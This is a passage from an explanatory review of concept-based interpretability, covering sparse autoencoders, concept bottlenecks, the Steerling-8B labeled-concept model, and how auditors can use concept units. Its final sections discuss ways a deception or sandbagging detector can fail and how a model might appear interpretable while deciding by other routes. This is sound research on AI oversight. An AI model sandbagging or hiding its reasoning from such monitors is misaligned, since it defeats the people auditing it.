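They also question whether the concepts are simple enough to explain the classes. If a network recognizes bathrooms by first recognizing toilets and bathtubs, those objects should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on another network's features and scored them on a scale adjusted for how common each concept is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For bird photographs,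 it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because several weak signals can combine into a stronger one. If three independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. A network could therefore recognize bathrooms well from fixtures it recognizes poorly. But when every concept in an explanation is harder to learn than the class, it is at least as likely that the network recognizes the room some other way and that the fixtures just tend to appear in such rooms.

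The last problem concerns the people who read the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people photographs with lists of concepts and asked them to mark which concepts were present, then to pick which of four scenes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people noticed | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
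| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs only | (no concepts) | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Given a choice between lists of 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit applies to a single explanation, so a large dictionary could stay within it by showing only the few concepts that matter for each answer. The limit is also based on how many concepts people can manage, not on how many categories a network has.

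### Whether people need new words

The earlier proposal by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim to invent words for machine concepts rests on an argument like this:

1. A model forms whatever categories help with its training task.
2. Human words mark the distinctions that people have needed to make.
3. So some of a model's categories will have no word, and the nearest existing word will misdescribe them.
4. People therefore need new words for those categories.

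The example of the rotating numbers supports the third step. Someone with only words like "even" and "small" would have misdescribed the network, and more examples of even numbers would not have helped.

One reply is that people can accurately describe a category they have no word for by combining familiar words, as in "numbers on the right-hand side of the circle." Musicians even have a name for the order of numbers around that circle (0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on). When the twelve notes of the scale are arranged in that order, they call it the circle of fourths. Most people don't know the term, so which vocabulary counts as "existing" depends on the reader.

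Another reply is that labels can fit activations poorly either because no suitable word exists or because nobody has tried the right one yet. In the Othello case, "black" and "white" fitted badly, and the solution was to try different familiar words. If Li and colleagues had invented a word for whatever their non-linear probe was reading, they might have stopped looking for a simpler description.

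People who learn a new word from examples may apply it to new cases differently from the model, as they may with existing words. People who notice just over half of 32 familiar concepts in a photograph will also not easily learn hundreds of unfamiliar ones.

Nanda and colleagues describe a case where the facts may not settle which label is right. Suppose a model that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call the neuron a non-linear representation of distance or, since Newton's law uses the squared distance, a linear representation of the quantity that matters. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". Both descriptions predict the same behavior, so choosing between them is harmless. The choice between "black" and "mine" does matter, because a linear unit for "mine" works on every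 turn and one for "black" does not.

The argument shows that a fixed list of everyday words will sometimes be inadequate, but not that human language as a whole is inadequate. New words seem most useful as abbreviations, once researchers have worked out what a category contains.

### Dictionaries found without labels

Leaving a dictionary unlabeled does not avoid the problem, even though nobody chooses the categories in advance. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so we cannot choose between them by how well they do it. Rocchi and colleagues call this non-identifiability. For example, two dictionaries can rebuild the four activations from the toy Othello model equally well. Dictionary A has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and dictionary B has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

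| Activation | Units active in A | Unit active in B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | "Mine" and "Black's turn" | "Mine on Black's turn" |
| (−1, 1) | "Yours" and "Black's turn" | "Yours on Black's turn" |
| (1, −1) | "Mine" and "White's turn" | "Mine on White's turn" |
| (−1, −1) | "Yours" and "White's turn" | "Yours on White's turn" |

Both dictionaries have four rows and rebuild every activation perfectly, so in a sparse autoencoder the penalty on active units decides between them. A uses two units at 1 for each activation, for a penalty of 2α. B uses only one unit, which is active at about 1.41 if B's rows have length 1 like A's. Its penalty is then about 1.41α, so training favors B.

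But if the model relies only on the first number to choose a move, A has a unit for exactly what the model uses, and B has none. Choosing by sparsity therefore assumes that the model's true categories are the ones that need the fewest active units, and in this example that assumption is wrong.

People then bring human categories back when they name the units. B's first unit is active only for discs that are "mine" on Black's turn, and all of those discs are black. A person who looks at examples and thinks in terms of colors will call the unit "black", and nothing in the examples will contradict the name. The unit stays off for black discs on White's turn, but the person can't learn that from examples chosen because they activate the unit.

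Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, found a similar problem in a real comparison. They trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version (94% accurate) with the final one (98% accurate). They broke each version's activations into unlabeled concepts and showed each concept through the images where it was strongest. With one common method, the two sets of images were practically indistinguishable. A sparse autoencoder also failed to explain the difference. The images where a concept is strongest are usually the clearest ones, but the two versions differed on images that the weaker version was unsure about.

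Their own method looks for images that one network places close together and the other places far apart. It shows where two networks group images differently without requiring anyone to name a concept first. But their success measure counts how often pairs of images are closer together in one network than in the other. The method searches for nearly the same thing, so its high scores are somewhat weaker evidence that it works.

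Sparsity can also make an otherwise well-labeled unit fail to activate on some examples of its concept. An image of a tennis racket should activate both a general unit for tennis and a specific one for rackets. Activating both incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one unit that covers everything, so training may produce a racket unit that also encodes tennis, while the tennis unit stays off. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who used the tennis unit to search for images of tennis would then miss many of the rackets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders for images arrange their units from general to specific. They found that absorption systematically damaged these hierarchies, and they also describe a softer form in which the general unit weakens as the specific one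 grows stronger.

Results on the Othello model are mixed. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes and concluded that the autoencoders separate the parts of a position more robustly, while the probes mainly find features that help with classification. But an earlier attempt to find the directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" with an autoencoder recovered only a small share of them.

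Cao and colleagues looked for illegal moves without using labels, by measuring how far the activations jump from one move to the next. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, this measure scored about 0.68 in the raw activations and about 0.75 in the units of the best autoencoder. But they needed to know which moves were illegal to tell which of the eight kinds of autoencoder they tried was best.

### Concept cones and random autoencoders

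Rocchi and colleagues compare labeled and unlabeled dictionaries by treating both as cones. A dictionary's concept cone contains every activation that its rows $d_i$ can build by adding, without subtracting:

$$\Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i d_i\;:\;\alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

A concept bottleneck model fits this description because its concept scores are never negative, and neither are the amounts in a sparse autoencoder. Rocchi and colleagues treat the labeled concepts as a partial reference. If an autoencoder has found sensible structure, they expect a few of its rows to combine to give each labeled direction, but they don't expect it to match all the labeled concepts and nothing else. Both dictionaries pass this test in the toy Othello model, since "mine" is a single row of A and is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1) in B.

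They use several measures, of which three matter most here. Coverage is the share of the labeled directions that the autoencoder's rows can rebuild:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

where $v_i$ is a labeled direction and $\hat v_i$ is the closest that a sparse sum of the rows comes to it. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labeled units' activity that a linear formula can predict from the autoencoder's units. Alignment measures how closely each of the autoencoder's units matches its nearest labeled concept, both in direction and in which images activate it.

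As a control, they ran the same measures on an autoencoder with random, untrained rows. They did this for three image networks (ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2), using the bird photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

| Images and network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random | Alignment, trained | Alignment, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
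| Birds, ViT | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Birds, DINOv2 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.127 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.343 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.353 | 0.164 |

The random autoencoder has much better coverage every time, which Rocchi and colleagues attribute to its lack of learned structure. Its rows point in all directions, so combining them can produce almost any vector. In a plane, for example, combining three arrows at equal angles can produce any direction, whatever the arrows stand for.

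The $R^2$ results depend on the images. On the birds with ResNet-50, random rows predict the labeled concepts with an $R^2$ of 0.85, close to the trained autoencoder's 0.96. Reporting only the 0.96 would make training look far more important than it was. The small gap resembles the earlier finding that random phrases can replace chosen concepts. On ImageNet, the trained autoencoder predicts the labeled concepts two to four times as well as random rows do, so training captures something there that random rows miss.

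Alignment is low even for the trained autoencoders on birds, partly because Rocchi and colleagues average it over the autoencoder's units rather than over the labeled concepts. A dictionary that contained every labeled concept exactly, plus thousands of other units, would still score low.

The kind of autoencoder also matters. Across six kinds tested on the bird data with ResNet-50, coverage ranged from 0.25 to 0.73 and $R^2$ from 0.69 to 0.98. Allowing more active units improved coverage and $R^2$ but made the directions match less closely. Rocchi and colleagues recommend a middle setting, which is reasonable for someone who wants units that people will recognize. But if settings are chosen for their agreement with human labels, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the model has those categories.

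One weakness of the reference is that, for the main results, it was a jointly trained bottleneck model, the kind whose units are most likely to leak, although Rocchi and colleagues say that other kinds led to similar conclusions. When they replaced the labeled directions with random ones, every score fell, so the agreement depends on the human labels. They also warn that these labels reflect people's choices and biases and are not the ground truth.

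### Scoring autoencoders against human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) build the random baseline into the score. They look for a small group of units that is active on images that people gave a certain label and inactive on the rest. They measure the match with the F1 score, which is high only if the group is active on most of the labeled images and few others.

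Suppose people have labeled images 1 to 4 "striped". One unit is active on images 1 and 2, and another on 3, 4 and 5. The procedure picks the first unit, because it is active only on images labeled "striped", then sets aside images 1 and 2 and picks a unit that matches the rest. Adding the second unit raises the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.89. The procedure would not pick a duplicate of the first unit, because it would add nothing.

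The procedure counts a concept as present if any of its units is active. This works for a concept that an autoencoder has split into cases, such as narrow stripes and wide ones. It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' own example, in which "striped belly" is split between a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies, because identifying a striped belly requires both units to be active.

A larger dictionary has more units to choose from, so some will match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score an untrained autoencoder gets under the same procedure. This correction is roughly equivalent to selectivity for a probe, but it applies to a whole dictionary.

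Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. The units matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. A unit that tracked a species with striped bellies, rather than the stripes themselves, would fail this test if nothing else about the bird changed. Of the measures they tried, only their matching score and this test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less accurately to the edited images, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes.

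These tests make it much harder for a random dictionary to pass as meaningful. But Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people have annotated. A dictionary that captured rotating numbers perfectly would score badly if the annotations were "even" and "less than 6". Editing the image tests what a unit responds to, but doesn't show whether the network uses that unit.

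## Training a language model on labeled concepts: Steerling-8B

Most of the models discussed so far either learned without labels or learned a short list of them for one task. Guide Labs used far more labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters released in February 2026. It labeled the training text with 33,732 concepts, so the model learned human categories, or a language model's version of them, while it learned language. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token it writes to human-understandable concepts, its input and its training data. If training can shape a model to fit its labels at this scale, the labels should describe the model accurately as a result of that training.

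Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to fill in hidden tokens in a text from the rest. It generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time.

### How 500 million tags became 33,732 labels

Most of the concepts were derived from tags that a language model, Mistral Small, had given to samples of training text, rather than written by hand. The 500 million tags included about 14 million distinct ones. Madsen and colleagues grouped these into 80,000 clusters of tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 clusters that scored too low. Mistral then read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a name and a one-sentence description. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The researchers added 126 more from fixed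 lists: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 relevant to AI alignment.

The list reflects the text it came from. Science makes up 38% of it, and there are thousands of concepts from mathematics alone.

A smaller model learned to apply the labels and then labeled the whole corpus in chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral graded samples from each stage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a concept is only weakly or tangentially present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts made from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the smaller model's labels, so a typical label marks something moderately present in the text. People who graded small matched samples gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral did, so Mistral doesn't seem to have been lenient, even though it was grading work that began with its own tags.

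### What people recognized

To find out whether the concepts made sense to people, Madsen and colleagues collected the words most typical of the text with each label. They scored each word $w$ for a concept $c$ by its lift:

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in text labeled "soccer" and one word in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

Nine people saw lists of high-lift words for 100 concepts, without the names. They wrote their own names and rated whether the words formed a recognizable concept. In 55% of the 303 responses they did, in 27% the rating was borderline, and in 17% the person found the words incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

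| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

Mistral had an advantage because its input included the tags behind each concept, while the people saw only the word lists. But its names were not arbitrary, since names of similar concepts scored more than a point lower. A sample of 100 is very unlikely to include any of the eight alignment labels, so the study provides little evidence about them.

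The study also compared names with text without using any part of Steerling-8B. It suggests that people can make sense of most of the labels, but it did not test whether a unit trained on a label matches that label.

### How the module splits a prediction

Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state $h$. The concept module rewrites $h$ as a sum of three parts:

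$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{known concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a label, a vector $K_i$ and an amount $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels, so people have to name them after training, as with a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports unknown concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$ after subtracting the known and unknown parts.

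The output layer scores each token $y$ by multiplying $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so the score splits the same way:

$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_i k_iK_i\cdot W_y+\sum_j u_jU_j\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (5, 3), and the score for "rain" is their sum, 8:

| Part | How the module computes it | Share of the hidden state | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
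| Known concept "weather" | 1 × (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (6, 2) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Residual | (5, 3) minus the rows above | (1, 0) | 1 |

The split is exact whatever vectors we use. For example, if we replace the vector for "weather" with an arbitrary one, (−2, 1), its contribution becomes −1, the residual becomes (4, 1) and contributes 5, and the total is still 8.

Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual included, the sum is identical to the original hidden state. So when Steerling-8B is writing normally, removing the module and sending $h$ straight to the output layer would produce the same text. A dictionary fitted to a finished model has the same property. Editing a concept's amount changes the output only if the residual stays fixed, because recalculating the residual afterward cancels the edit.

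Steerling-8B differs from a fitted dictionary in its training. The researchers randomly dropped 10% of the residual during training, and later 30%, so the model could not always rely on it. Training therefore favors putting useful information into the concepts.

Each known concept also has two separate sets of parameters, one for reading its amount from the hidden state and one, $K_i$, for writing its contribution. The labels directly train the first set, while $K_i$, the vector that affects the output, gets its meaning less directly.

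### The four losses

Training minimizes the sum of four losses with equal weights. The language loss penalizes wrong guesses for hidden tokens.

The concept loss compares the amounts with the labels. A label covers a whole chunk and doesn't show which tokens express the concept, so the module first combines the amounts $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the hidden tokens $t$ into one probability for the chunk:

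$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

One token with a high amount is enough to make the probability high, and so are many tokens with low amounts. For example, an amount of 0.02 at each of 100 tokens gives a probability of 87%.

This leaves room for leakage. Suppose a chunk labeled "sports" has two hidden tokens. The chunk probability is 0.9 whether their amounts are 0.9 and 0 or 0 and 0.9. The model could therefore use the choice of token to carry unrelated information without changing the concept loss. In the earlier coin example, leakage slightly increased the loss.

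The concept loss also counts a missing label as proof that the concept is absent. When the labeling model misses a concept that is in the text, training penalizes Steerling-8B for detecting it. The known units therefore learn the labeling model's consistent omissions as well as the concepts.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to rebuild whatever the true labels leave out:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j u_jU_j-\Big(h-\sum_i k_i^{\text{true}}K_i\Big)\Big\rVert^2$$

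The independence loss penalizes linear relations between the known and unknown parts, so that the two don't carry the same information. This loss and the one before it train only the unknown concepts.

### Feeding in the true labels

Madsen and colleagues recognize that the language loss can make known units carry information beyond their labels. To counter this, they replaced the model's values for those units with the true labels, so that the output layer would learn to work with clean values. They did this all of the time early in pretraining and half of the time by the midpoint.

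They tested this schedule on a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. When they phased out the true labels completely, the model predicted words as well as before, but its concept vectors matched their names much less closely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the match stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the true labels stayed in use half of the time. The lower score is consistent with the units having started to carry other useful information, but the test does not measure leakage directly.

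In independent training, the task half learns only from true labels. Steerling-8B is closer to joint training, especially in its later stages. Over a further 150 billion tokens of training, Madsen and colleagues phased out the true labels, because nobody supplies them when the model is in use. In the same stage, they increased how often they dropped the residual, to 30%. Both changes make the prediction depend more on the concepts, but they also make known units more likely to leak.

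### What the four measures miss

Madsen and colleagues track four measures. They report them after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, after the further 150 billion tokens (mid-training), and after teaching the model to follow instructions:

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
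| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The published concept loss of 0.002 is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. In a test on new text, the labeling model assigned about eight labels per chunk. A model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0022. That also rounds to 0.002, so the published figure can't be used to judge how well the units detect their concepts. They probably detect something, since the loss fell as Madsen and colleagues trained larger models, but accuracy for each concept would be much more informative.

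Concept contribution is the share of the output score that comes from the known and unknown concepts together:

$$\frac{|\text{known}|+|\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}|+|\text{unknown}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

In the "rain" example, labeled and unlabeled concepts together supply 7/8, or 87.5%, almost the same as the 87.6% for the mid-trained model. But "weather", the only labeled concept, supplies 3/8. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure for Steerling-8B, so labeled concepts could supply anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 87.6%.

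Changing only the unknown concepts, which have no labels, can raise concept contribution by about ten points. In one experiment on the smaller model, concept contribution was 80% when the unknown concepts' vectors were compressed to save memory and about 90% when they were not. The known concepts matched their names equally well in both cases.

Because concept contribution is calculated from absolute values, it can also be high when the concepts have no net effect on the score. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 20/21, or 95%, even though the total score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

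The independence loss measures only linear relations between the known and unknown parts. If a "sports" unit also carries information about gender but the unknown concepts carry none, the two parts can still be perfectly independent. The penalty may even help keep gender information in the "sports" unit, because it changes only the unknown concepts and would remove the information from them instead. The loss also depends on the scale of the contributions, so doubling every unknown contribution would quadruple it without making the two parts any more closely related.

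To measure known concept alignment, Madsen and colleagues find the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most, then use Mistral to rate how well those tokens match the concept's name and description. This measures only a unit's effect on the output. A unit could raise the scores of sports words and still be activated by something other than sports. The measure may also underrate concepts without a typical vocabulary, such as sarcasm. No pretraining loss directly rewarded this match, so a score of 3.73 is fairly good evidence that the vectors learned something related to their names.

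None of the four measures tests for leakage inside the known units, and Madsen and colleagues report no other test for it. They can already feed in true labels, so they could check whether the model predicts words better with its own amounts than with the labels. Part of any gain would not be leakage, since the model's amounts can vary from token to token while a label covers a whole chunk. Rounding the amounts to 0 or 1 at each token would help separate leakage from the effect of this variation.

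### What went wrong in training

The independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes in the training schedule, which by then hid most of the tokens and made the model rely more on its own concept amounts. The problem had not appeared in their smaller experiments.

In mid-training, the developers hid fewer tokens and added a penalty for linear relations between the known concepts and the residual. The loss fell by 19%, but rose during instruction training to 2.863, above its earlier peak. By this measure, the chat version has the most overlap between labeled and unlabeled information. The developers suggest that instructions and answers may express concepts differently from ordinary text, but the cause is unclear.

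Guide Labs also tried removing the residual from the smaller model. Concept contribution became 100% by definition, but the model got much worse at predicting words. Its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short passage from four options fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would get 25%. Guide Labs kept the residual, which its software page calls a "small correction term". That description understates its importance, since removing it eliminated almost half of the smaller model's advantage over guessing.

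The clearest warning came from steering. To steer Steerling-8B toward a concept, the researchers add its vector to the hidden state in several layers before the module. They tested this on 72 concepts and compared it with naming and describing the concept in the prompt. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
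|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages. Before mid-training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did but had a lower combined score, because its text was worse. Most of this gap in quality came from prompts improving the writing, since steering lowered quality by only 0.136 compared with unsteered text.

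About a third of the concepts had a more basic problem. The unit's own amount stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added the concept's vector. Training had not connected the part that reads the concept to the vector that writes it, even though both have the same name.

### Teaching the model to respond to steering

Madsen and colleagues concluded that steering failed because the model had never been steered during training. They therefore added concept vectors during mid-training, using about 400 million individually labeled tokens. One new loss trained a concept's unit to become active when they added its vector. Another trained the model to predict words typical of the concept.

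In a short trial, the combined steering score was 1.088 without these losses and 1.189 with them, and general ability hardly changed. The full mid-trained model scored 1.148, close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the pretrained model. Mid-training improved the model in many ways, so prompting might work better on it too.

Averaging also hides failures. If one text gets a perfect score for concept and zero for quality, and another gets the reverse, both averages are 1 and so is the combined score, although neither text is useful. When the researchers combined the ratings for each text before averaging, the mid-trained model scored 0.963, up from 0.843. They don't report this figure for prompts.

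The new losses make steering more useful but weaken it as evidence, because a successful edit may show only that the model learned to respond to edits. They also reward outputs that use a concept's typical words, so training now affects known concept alignment, although that alignment rose only slightly.

Suppressing a concept raises a similar issue. The researchers subtract the concept's vector from the hidden state and also lower the output scores of the words the concept makes more likely. They leave other words alone because plain subtraction raises the scores of unrelated ones. For example, suppressing a concept about publishing this way promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Lowering scores at the last step can keep words out of the text whether or not earlier layers used the concept to determine the output.

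### Whether larger models become easier to understand

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of many sizes, both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. All four measures improved with more computing power, and the researchers conclude that, by these measures, models become easier to understand as they grow.

Whether Steerling-8B's independence loss was better or worse than expected depends on the formula used to predict it. The actual loss was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted from computing power alone. A second formula, which uses the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately, fitted the small diffusion models more closely. It predicted 0.62, much better than the actual result.

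Training on labeled concepts seems to reduce the model's ability only modestly. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Comparisons between small models with and without the module also suggest a small loss that does not grow with model size.

The two models in each of those pairs learned from the same text, one with labels and one without, so comparing them could show how much the labels reshaped the model. Madsen and colleagues compared how well the pairs predict text, but not which categories they use. If probes found most of the 33,732 concepts in the models without labels, in a form that those models use, the labels would mainly have organized categories that language models learn anyway. If not, the categories would be a product of the labeling, and explanations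 of Steerling-8B would be of little use for understanding other models.

### Training a model to look interpretable

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Steerling-8B*, objects that the concept loss is a case of the "Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The concern is that Steerling-8B might learn to display the right concepts but make its decisions without using them, so that it only appears interpretable.

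Guide Labs answers that its concepts lie on the path to the output. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that reliable control has to be part of a model's design. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* goes further, saying that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

The answer counters the strongest version of the objection, because a known concept with a large contribution does account for part of a token's score, which a probe can't establish. But predictions can also go through 101,196 unlabeled concepts and the residual, so "every prediction" is too strong. The module also comes after all 32 of the model's layers. It can show which concepts raise the score of "rain" at the last step, but not how computation in the earlier layers led to the topic of weather.

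The concept loss also creates little pressure to hide a concept, because it rewards agreement with the labels, and keeping a unit off when its label is present does not reduce the loss.

The labels describe the text rather than the model's internal state. If one label is "deception", a story about a con artist will probably get it, and the unit for that concept will learn to be active there. A false statement that reads like a true one probably won't get the label, so the concept loss will train the unit to stay off, even if earlier layers contain the information that the statement is false. This can happen without any concealment by the model, because the unit is trained to match the labels.

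## What an audit can conclude from labeled concept units

Auditors examine a model to find out how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives users or treats men and women differently. How much labeled units can help depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

### Four claims about a concept

Let X be a concept such as gender or deception. An auditor might want to make any of four claims about it:

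| Claim | Evidence it needs | Error that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | A probe reads X far better than it reads arbitrary labels, including on new kinds of input, and the model uses what the probe reads | The probe detects something that only accompanies X in the labeled examples |
| The model does not use X | The output stays the same when the auditor changes X in the input, and when the auditor removes all readable information about X from the activations | Another unit or the residual carries X |
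| X caused this output | Changing only the unit for X, within its normal range, changes this output as the meaning of X predicts | The unit also carries something else, which made the difference |
| Suppressing X removes the behavior | The behavior disappears on new prompts, the model's other abilities survive, and suppressing unrelated concepts has no such effect | The edit only blocks certain words, or the behavior continues by another route |

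The hardest claim to establish is that a model does not use X. One good edit can show that X affects an output, but ruling X out requires checking every route by which X could affect it.

Claims about representation can fail badly when the labeled examples differ in something besides the labeled concept. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. It caught 89% of cases when the texts came from a mix of models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. The detector had learned to tell the models apart. It worked from text, but a probe on activations could make the same mistake. Sinha and Zhang describe a similar failure in concept bottleneck models, which still gave a value for a concept after researchers had covered the part of the image that showed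 it.

### A hiring score with a hidden gender gap

Suppose a model scores job applications with two labeled units:

$$\text{score}=2.0\times\text{sports}+0\times\text{gender}$$

Two applicants both play rugby, so both have the label "sports":

| Applicant | Sports unit | Contribution of sports | Contribution of gender | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Woman | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

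The explanation attributes the whole gap of 0.6 to sports and none of it to gender. An auditor checks this by editing the units. Changing the gender unit never changes the score, and lowering the sports unit by 0.1 lowers the score by exactly 0.2. The two units also account for the entire score. The auditor concludes that the model favors athletes and ignores gender.

But the applicants have the same sports label, so the label can't explain why their scores differ. If the auditor sets the sports unit to the label's value, 1, for both applicants, they both score 2.0. Something the label doesn't record must have made the unit higher for the man. It could be gender, or it could be that he plays for a national team while she plays only on occasional weekends.

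To find out, the auditor should have changed only the gendered details in the woman's application, such as her first name and the words "women's rugby team". Suppose this raises her sports unit from 0.6 to 0.85, which raises her score from 1.2 to 1.7. Gendered wording then accounts for 0.5 of the gap, and other differences between the applications account for 0.1. The auditor also needs a comparison edit, such as replacing her name with another woman's, to see how much the unit changes when the gender stays the same. Because one pair of applicants could be unusual, the auditor should repeat both edits on many applications and compare the unit's average for men and women with the same label.

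The sports unit also encodes gender, so the gender unit's weight of zero does not show that the model ignores gender. The sports unit caused the gap, but mostly not through the applicants' interest in sports. Suppressing the gender unit would leave the gap unchanged. Fixing the sports unit at its label value would remove the gap but also discard real differences in how much sport the applicants play.

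### Why a silent unit is weak evidence

Auditors may also want to cite a unit that stayed off, for instance to argue that a model was not deceiving anyone. Suppose the unit is active on a share $r$ of deceptive outputs and stays off on a share $s$ of honest ones. If it stays off, the odds that the output is deceptive become

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-r}{s}$$

If 10% of outputs are deceptive, and a deception unit is active on 85% of deceptive outputs and silent on 85% of honest ones, then its silence lowers the chance that an output is deceptive to about 2%. If both shares are 50%, the chance stays at 10%. The auditor needs to know $r$, the share of deceptive outputs that activate the unit, for the kind of deception they are worried about, which may differ from the kind in the labeled examples.

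A unit can stay off even when its concept is present. The model may hold the information in another form, or a more specific unit may respond instead. The training labels may have missed similar cases, so the unit learned not to respond to them. Someone may also have suppressed the unit deliberately. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that alter an image so that a model's units no longer detect a concept, while the predicted class stays the same.

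The model may also have no single unit for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not store anything that corresponds to "discovered attack", because each move may just be the best one its search found. They expect simple forms of deception to rely on separate mechanisms, so a unit that detects one form could stay inactive during another.

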